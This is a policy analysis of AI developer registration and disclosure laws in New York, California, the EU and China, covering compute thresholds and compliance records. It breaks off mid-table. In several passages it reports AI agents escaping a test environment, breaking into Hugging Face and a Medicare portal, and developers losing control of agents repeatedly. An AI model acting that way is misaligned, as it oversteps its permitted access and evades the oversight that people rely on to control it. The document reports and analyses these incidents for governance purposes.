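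The filing might save officials a few hours with a famous company and several days with an obscure one that has complicated ownership. Those days could matter during an attack. Registration probably deters little, because companies large enough to register already expect investigators to find them. A register may not help investigators trace modified copies of open-weight models, which, like homemade guns, may leave no trail.

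New York's public list is also unlikely to have an effect like the toxics inventory's. Investors can learn from it that a company has trained a large model and earns a lot of money, which they almost certainly knew already. Adding each model's training compute would let them compare models, but compute doesn't measure harm the way tonnes of a toxic chemical do, and companies might even boast about a high figure. Publishing the number of serious incidents would be more like the inventory, though it would also give developers a reason to classify fewer incidents as serious.

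New York does hold large developers to prior statements, but outside the register. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Because each developer writes its own framework, its lawyers may prefer promises that are too vague to break.

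### Registering training runs and safety tests

A register could instead require developers to file specific plans before a large training run. Each developer might list the planned training compute, the dangerous abilities it intends to test for, the version of each test, and the result that would delay release. After the run, the developer would report what it did and explain any changes from the plan.

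Requiring developers to name their safety tests in advance would address the same problem as clinical trial registration. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any given version of a safety test. A developer that tries five versions and reports the most reassuring result has an 83% chance of getting a pass to report, assuming the results are independent. If it has to name one version in advance and report that result, the chance is 30%. Even an honest developer might report selectively, because engineers can usually find a reason to think the test that failed was badly designed.

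Plans for training and testing AI models change more often than plans for drug trials, and for good reasons. A developer may extend a training run because the model is still improving, or replace a test because its questions have leaked into the training data. The register should therefore allow amendments but keep every earlier version with its date. Sensitive details could stay confidential, since a public description of a test could help someone train a model to pass it.

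An entry filed in advance could still be nearly useless if the developer had already run the tests informally, or if nobody compared the plan with the final report. Medical journals have had both problems with registered trials. Comparing the plan with the report requires someone who understands the tests. The entry would also give the state early warning of the run, which might be the greater benefit.

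### Evidence that would show an effect

Researchers will struggle to tell whether New York's register makes developers behave more safely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the register in the same article as the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, so the register's effect will be hard to separate from the effects of those duties. Gun researchers have the same problem separating registration from licensing. California has no register, but it is a poor comparison because the same companies operate in both states.

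The number of reported incidents will be a misleading measure of registration's effect at first, since it may rise simply because reporting has become compulsory. It will still be a weak measure later. If developers have an average of ten serious incidents a year, chance alone will produce seven or fewer in about 22% of years, so a fall from ten to seven would be little evidence that registration had reduced incidents. The models and their uses will also be changing, which could affect the number.

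Traceability is easier to test. The state could record how long officials take to reach a responsible person after each incident, and compare registered developers with unregistered ones of similar size. It could also run drills in which an official starts with only the evidence a victim would have. Either method would show whether the register speeds up the response, but not whether it prevents incidents.

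The best evidence on whether public exposure changes developers' behaviour would be a measure they don't produce themselves, like the EPA's air monitors. Independent testers could run the same safety tests before and after a register began publishing results. If developers' published scores improved much more than the independent ones, the register would mostly have changed what developers reported.

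The effect of advance filing could be measured most rigorously, because each model provides many comparisons. Twenty models with ten planned tests each would give 200 chances to check whether a developer ran the test it had promised and reported the result. An authority could also require advance filing for a random half of the models and ask every developer for a complete, confidential list of its tests after the run. If developers omitted unfavourable results less often for the selected models, the filing requirement would be the likely reason.

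## How AI developers have complied with disclosure rules so far

New York has no compliance rate yet, but AI developers already have to disclose other information in California, the European Union and China. The largest companies have mostly produced the required documents, but have been less open about whether they follow them and about what goes wrong in testing.

### California's safety frameworks

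California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

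California keeps no register, so nobody knows exactly how many companies the law applies to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no model had yet crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, which would mean the law applied to no one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought a few models had crossed it, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

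Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. In *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, written that month, Kira Nolan found no separate document from Google DeepMind and wondered whether xAI would publish one or risk fines.

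However, the law doesn't require a separate document, so a company could rely on an older, voluntary framework that covers the required topics. All six companies named above had published some kind of safety framework by the end of 2025. If the law applied to all six, then by May 2026 two (33%) had written a document for it, but all six had complied if their older frameworks were adequate. Only the attorney general or a court can settle whether they were, and neither has tried.

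Even a compliance rate of 100% would be weak evidence of how developers respond to a demanding law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror the industry's own practice passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Filing took these companies little effort because they had already done most of the work. New York's statement is also easy to prepare, but for private companies it includes a list of owners, which they don't normally publish.

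Developers have resisted rules that required them to disclose information they valued more. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to describe their training data. *Bloomberg Government's xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (2025)* quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

### Promises that developers may have broken

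The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards to keep a model at that level from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said the company hadn't applied them.

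OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Some safety researchers thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had broken the framework.

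The later allegations are easier to check. In its May framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The company said it was confident that it complied with the law.

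The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check whether the tiers are missing. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its older assessments served the same purpose, but that is hard to argue in the case of loss of control. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the company would owe $3 million, about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

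Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes similar problems at other companies:

- In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but it first pointed to the older model's evaluations. It later said it had run additional ones.
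- xAI set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule didn't apply to a coding model. A later model scored 49%. At least the first of these releases came before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have broken that law.
- Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company kept its more detailed commitments in a separate voluntary policy, and in February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

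Anthropic's choice is the most important of these for anyone designing a register. The company met the deadline and may well be following its framework exactly, partly because the framework commits it to so little. If a law lets developers write their own obligations, compliance can rise without any change in what they do.

### What California did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, neither confirmed nor denied an investigation after the February allegation. His office acted publicly only after experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the end of September, Bonta had announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

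California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. California had collected no publicly known penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026.

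In the lawsuit, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, OpenAI resisted investigators' requests for facts it had not chosen to release, even though it had published its framework and filed its routine reports.

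A year earlier, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The warning has been accurate so far. A non-profit found the missing risk tiers, and the company that OpenAI's agents attacked discovered the break-in.

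### The EU's code of practice and first requests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, finished in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

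These numbers don't give a compliance rate, because Meta could refuse the code and still meet its legal duties in another way, and many signatories were small firms that had probably never trained a model above 10^25 operations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a provider can satisfy the code while disclosing little, because the code lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

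Safety reports contain many such decisions. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success at the task, which avoids underestimating a model that could have done it but refused. Another company might count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score. OpenAI disclosed its choice, but Martino Lena argues that nothing obliged it to identify the choice as a judgement and defend it.

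The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published the full list.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, drafted the required documentation, and appointed a representative. He infers that it also expects them to have signed the code or found another way to comply with it. The office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before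 the office, describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

The requests show that the Commission could already identify at least 30 providers without waiting for them to come forward. It has not said how many answered fully, or how many had notified it of a systemic-risk model under Article 52 before it sent the requests. The number of earlier notifications would be the best available evidence on registration, and the Commission could publish it without naming any providers.

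### China's filings

China's Cyberspace Administration had listed 302 filings for generative AI services by the end of 2024 and about 750 by the end of 2025. More than 400 other apps had completed a simpler local registration for products built on a model that someone else has already filed.

The regulator also pursues services that haven't filed. In 2024, district officials in Chongqing warned a company that was offering access to ChatGPT without a security assessment and told it to stop. A national campaign that began in April 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in its first phase. Its targets included unfiled services and tools for making fake nude images or cloning voices without consent, but the regulator did not say how many products fell into each category.

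We can't calculate a compliance rate without a breakdown, but the campaign's size suggests the rate may have been low. The list held about 440 services in mid-2025. If just a fifth of the 3,500 products were services that should have filed (an invented share), compliance before the campaign was about 39%. The rate was probably much higher among big companies, which need a filing to launch and advertise a chatbot. The missing services were more likely to be small, as in the American toxics inventory.

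In China, the number of filings more than doubled in 2025, but the number of services required to file may have too, so the growing list is not by itself evidence of success. Some of the delay between building a service and filing it also comes from the regulator rather than the company, because officials test a service before it opens.

### Employers and government departments

Rules for less powerful systems apply to far more organisations, and compliance with them has been worse. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

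In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit summaries and notices to candidates. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These percentages aren't compliance rates either. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An employer with nothing on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool because a recruiter was involved. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. If 100 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18% of those had posted an audit, but if only 20 did, the rate was 90%.

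The state comptroller checked the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two about these tools. Job candidates rarely know that software has scored them, so they are unlikely to complain. When the auditors telephoned the city's helpline to test it, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

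AI developers will find it harder to argue that New York State's law doesn't cover them, because coverage depends on a number of operations and a sum of money. However, they also make the first calculation of whether they are covered, and an office that waits for complaints could be as poorly informed as the city was.

The British government has struggled to get its own departments to disclose the algorithmic tools they use. In February 2024 it made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for them, requiring a public record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a use of AI since the requirement began. The government's site for these records held nine at the time, and by January 2025 it held 33, according to a later report by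 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

In an autumn 2023 survey, the National Audit Office counted 74 AI systems in use across 32 public bodies. Even if each of the 33 records matched one of those systems, the register would have covered only 45% of them. The true share could be higher, because some systems may not have needed a record, or lower, because departments had adopted more AI since the survey.

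British departments have no trade secrets to protect from competitors and can't claim not to know the government's own policy. But they faced no penalty for failing to file, and nobody's job depended on it. The number of records more than tripled within weeks of the newspaper report. Officials had already been preparing some of them, but the timing suggests that public embarrassment helped, so New York's public list could encourage compliance too.

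### Incidents that authorities learned of late

A developer can file every document on time and still not disclose accidents. Compliance with incident-reporting laws is a better test of openness than compliance with laws on frameworks, but the reporting laws do not seem to have covered several serious incidents in 2026.

In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It isn't clear how much of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing the breach and how much from it knowing but not telling anyone.

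OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to give notice of a serious breach of personal information it holds, so the duty would normally fall on the government agency whose portal the agent entered. The law places no similar duty on an intruder.

California's law, SB 53, probably didn't apply either. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other qualifying incidents are the theft of a model's parameters that leads to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that read a government database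 without hurting anyone would meet none of these descriptions unless it also deceived OpenAI in that way.

State officials also said that the much larger attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

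OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, though the Act may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The doubt arises because the Act excludes models used only for research before they go on the market, as Huxiu's commentary explains, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental.

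| Incident in 2026 | When others learned of it | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Australian government told in September | Probably not | Doubtful, for the same reason as Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face noticed first; OpenAI made it public in July | No, according to the state | Disputed; OpenAI reported it |
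| US government websites | Press reports in late September | Probably not | Doubtful |

The last row comes from Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations affected by its models. This voluntary disclosure was large, but it followed an attack that had already made headlines. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and one published case could include several losses of control, so we can't conclude that OpenAI hid three-quarters of its incidents. But only OpenAI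 could explain the difference, and Bonta says it has refused to provide the details.

These incidents began with models that developers use internally, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that California's and New York's laws also leave the contents of reports on such use largely up to the developer. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years (JD Supra's *California SB 53*).

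California could widen its definition of a reportable incident to include any unauthorised access to someone else's computers. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), recommends more generally that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A wider definition would probably have covered all three cases in the table. It would not have made the reports arrive sooner if the developer hadn't noticed the incident, because the 15-day reporting period begins on discovery. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

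## Which models the legal thresholds catch

California interpreted its definition of a reportable incident as excluding the attack on Hugging Face, and a definition of who must register can exclude developers in the same way. Suppose a state wants to know about every developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid, and 20 developers have such a model. Fourteen used more training compute than the legal threshold, 11 of those earn enough revenue for the law to apply, and nine of the 11 do business in the state. If all nine register, the compliance rate is 100%, but the registry covers only 45% of the developers the state wants to know about.

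### How developers count training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider generally counts all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities towards the EU's threshold. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out the computation used for safety testing and failed experiments.

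A provider that doesn't want to use the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens can work from its hardware records:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

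The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith may really have used 1.17 × 10^25, so a model slightly over the threshold can stay off the list. Outsiders can't easily check the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to verify what developers report.

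When a new model learns from an older model's answers, the provider can also leave the older model's training computation out of the new model's total. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, then 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model's total is a tenth of the EU's threshold, although much of its ability comes from the large one.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that later training made up 10% to 20% of total compute, and many observers expected that share to rise. The EU and New York count later training, which now looks like the better choice.

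### When a changed model is a new model

The Commission counts a model's main training run and everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A company that updates its chatbot every month therefore has to notify the Commission only once. Computation used for later updates is added to the model's total, so a model can cross the threshold after its release.

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10^25 operations, the modifier's threshold is 3 × 10^25. If the modifier can't learn or estimate the original figure, its threshold is a third of the EU's, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a company that used 10^25 operations on its changes would have to notify only if it couldn't learn or estimate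 the original figure. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either threshold for now.

New York's computation total includes the original training run and later modifications to an earlier model, as Morrison Foerster explains. On one reading, a bank with $500 million in revenue that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would have to register as a large frontier developer. The legislature probably didn't intend that, and it could fix this by specifying whose computation counts.

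### Why compute is only a proxy

Legislators care about what a model can do, and training compute is a rough guide to its abilities. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that a cloud provider could verify it, and that small companies can't afford enough of it to cross a high threshold. But they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter.

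By some estimates, techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Giving a model more time to work on each question also helps. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that reasons before answering, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing laws and found that none imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses when answering.

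A company can use less compute to train a stronger model than it used for a weaker one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages of training. GPT-5 was still the stronger model on most tests.

### Who falls outside each law

| Developer or model | EU: 10^25 | New York: 10^26 and $500 million revenue | California: 10^26 and $500 million revenue (no register) |
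|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a model at 3 × 10^25 | Must notify | Outside | Outside |
| Laboratory with a model above 10^26 and little revenue | Must notify | Need not register | Outside the duties on large developers |
| University doing academic research | Must notify if it markets the model | Exempt | No explicit exemption |
| Highly capable model below 10^25 | Only if the Commission designates it | Outside | Outside |
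| Model used only in-house | Disputed | Company registers, model not listed | Company has duties |

The low-revenue laboratory is a realistic case. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without a product to sell. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and New York's register wouldn't show it, because the 2026 amendment replaced the original law's compute-based definition of large developers with one based on revenue. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first earns $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028.

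Specialised models fall outside all three laws, which apply to general-purpose ones. A legislator worried about biological weapons could add a separate threshold, as President Biden's order did. But Heim and Koessler point out that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many laboratories.

### Models that stay inside the company

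The AI Act's exclusion for research before release, which left lawyers divided over the Hugging Face attack, may also exempt in-house models from the EU's duty to notify. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that runs European customer support on an unreleased model would probably have to notify, while one that uses the model only to design its successor might not.

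Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out a reading in which the Act covers in-house use unless the company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research. The dispute would then be over whether improving a commercial product counts as scientific research. This matters in practice because OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the Act.

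Under a narrow reading, a company must notify before training ends only if it plans to release the model. A company that plans to keep its model in-house has no duty to notify unless it later decides to release it. Basing the duty on training instead of release would remove this difference, but it would also create more paperwork for research projects that never affect anyone outside the company.

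New York avoids part of the problem by requiring anyone large enough who develops or operates a frontier model in the state to register, even if the model is unreleased. New York and California also require large developers to manage risks from using models "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress is weaker here because its enforcement provisions would apply only to systems released outside the company.

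### Staying just below a line

People often respond to a legal threshold by staying just under it. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated in 2016 that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Later work by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu suggests that many of these firms were under-reporting their staff rather than limiting it. An authority that relies on self-reported compute could have similar trouble telling whether a developer trained a smaller model or under-reported the compute it used.

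Manufacturers can also redesign a product to avoid a ban. After Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994, the gun maker Intratec replaced its banned TEC-DC9 pistol with the AB-10, a nearly identical gun without a threaded barrel. "AB" reportedly stood for "after ban".

The AI industry has designed chips to stay within legal thresholds. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and data transfer speed. Nvidia cut the transfer speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800. A year later the government extended the restrictions to cover the A800.

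There is no good evidence yet that any developer has limited a model's training compute to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to have an incentive to try, but this would be hard to detect because Epoch's compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. The leading companies also have little reason to do it for the EU's threshold, since their models are so far above it that they would have to give up most of the training. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, however, could get under the threshold by cutting a sixth. If the Commission asked every provider above 3 × 10^24 for a one-line declaration of training compute, it could see whether the reported figures clustered just below 10^25.

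### How a fixed line ages

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so more models exceed a fixed threshold over time. The models below it can also become more capable, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. The table applies both rates to a leading 2023 model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

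| Year | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^23 |

These are trends, not measurements, but DeepSeek's V3 fits them fairly well. It was trained with about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and in late 2024 it was at least as good as the original GPT-4.

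*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. Its method probably undercounts them. The Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). At six months of one person's time per model, as assumed earlier, the unit could check 72 models a year if it did nothing else.

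Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should rise with the frontier if legislators want to watch the most advanced models, but if they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, it should fall as that ability becomes cheaper to develop, unless society has learned to defend itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a training threshold is effective only if models below it are not dangerous. Judging by the last column of the table, that becomes harder to assume every year.

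### Moving the line

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026. New York and California set their thresholds in statute, so changing them requires a legislative vote.

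Regular revision keeps the rule simple, but it invites lobbying each time and makes planning harder. It may also achieve less than its supporters hope, since on the forecast above, raising the EU's threshold tenfold would remove only a little over half of the models. The case for raising it is also much stronger for expensive duties, such as risk assessment, than for a notice that takes a few days to prepare. A legislator could keep the current threshold for notification and raise it for all other duties.

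A relative definition would update automatically as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. That avoids repeated votes to update the definition, but a developer can't calculate before training whether its model will qualify, and a dangerous model would drop out of the definition merely because better ones had appeared.

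### Designation and capability tests

The Commission can correct for a threshold that is too high by designating models individually. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for designation concerns compute, so an efficient model with millions of users could qualify. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and the extra duties begin only when it informs the provider. If the model's weights are public by then, copies will be in circulation. Providers also can't predict a case-by-case decision as easily as they can check a model against a threshold. Clearer criteria would help, but the Commission set aside work on them in its 2026 plans, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

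The EU also lets a provider correct for a threshold that is too low by arguing that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, and the provider's duties continue while it considers the argument. The provider has to notify the Commission either way, so the register is no less complete.

Testing what models can do would measure the risk more directly, but the results depend on choices the developer makes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies one proposed test to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A developer would cross the threshold if its models' scores on a general capability index rose five times as fast as a baseline rate. The scores rose at 2.66 times the baseline rate when measured from a model released the previous November, and at 3.29 times when measured from a more recent model. Both results are below the threshold, but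 the choice of starting model changed the result by about a quarter. Anthropic also used its own selection of benchmarks, so its scores weren't directly comparable with public ones.

A capability test also comes too late to trigger registration, because nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too crude to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Registration doesn't determine whether an activity may go ahead, so a crude measure that is available early is good enough. Capability tests can then show which registered models need closer attention.

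### Registering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing. A company's spending is easier to audit than a model's training compute, and the rules would apply whichever training method the company uses and whether or not it releases the model. They could also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets.

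Spending thresholds miss cheap but dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, for example, is $1 billion over three years. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, and the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a company could pay for seven and stay under $1 billion. It would also need to pay for staff and many trial runs, and Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. But a company that copies published methods can skip many of those experiments. A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper.

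How a law combines its tests can matter as much as where it sets the thresholds. Because the FRONTIER Act also has a revenue test, it would not cover a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales, and neither does New York's law. If either law accepted high spending in place of high revenue, it would cover that laboratory without adding any small companies.

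## Registering chips, data centres and cloud customers

A law can also require registration of the hardware used to train a model, instead of the model or its developer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which can't be copied the way a file of parameters can. Each chip has a manufacturer, an owner and a location, so people outside the developer's organisation know something about it.

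Few companies make these chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares their supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. The 5,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, which take about two months to perform 10^25 operations, draw roughly 7 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. A run of 10^26 in the same time needs 50,000 chips and 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes use on average. An electricity company would notice a customer that large. But a developer willing to wait a year could do the same run with about 8,300 chips and 12 megawatts, and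 its electricity use would look like that of an ordinary data centre.

### A chip's path through a register

No single company knows both where a chip is and what it is computing, so a hardware register would have to combine several reports.

| Step | Who knows | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
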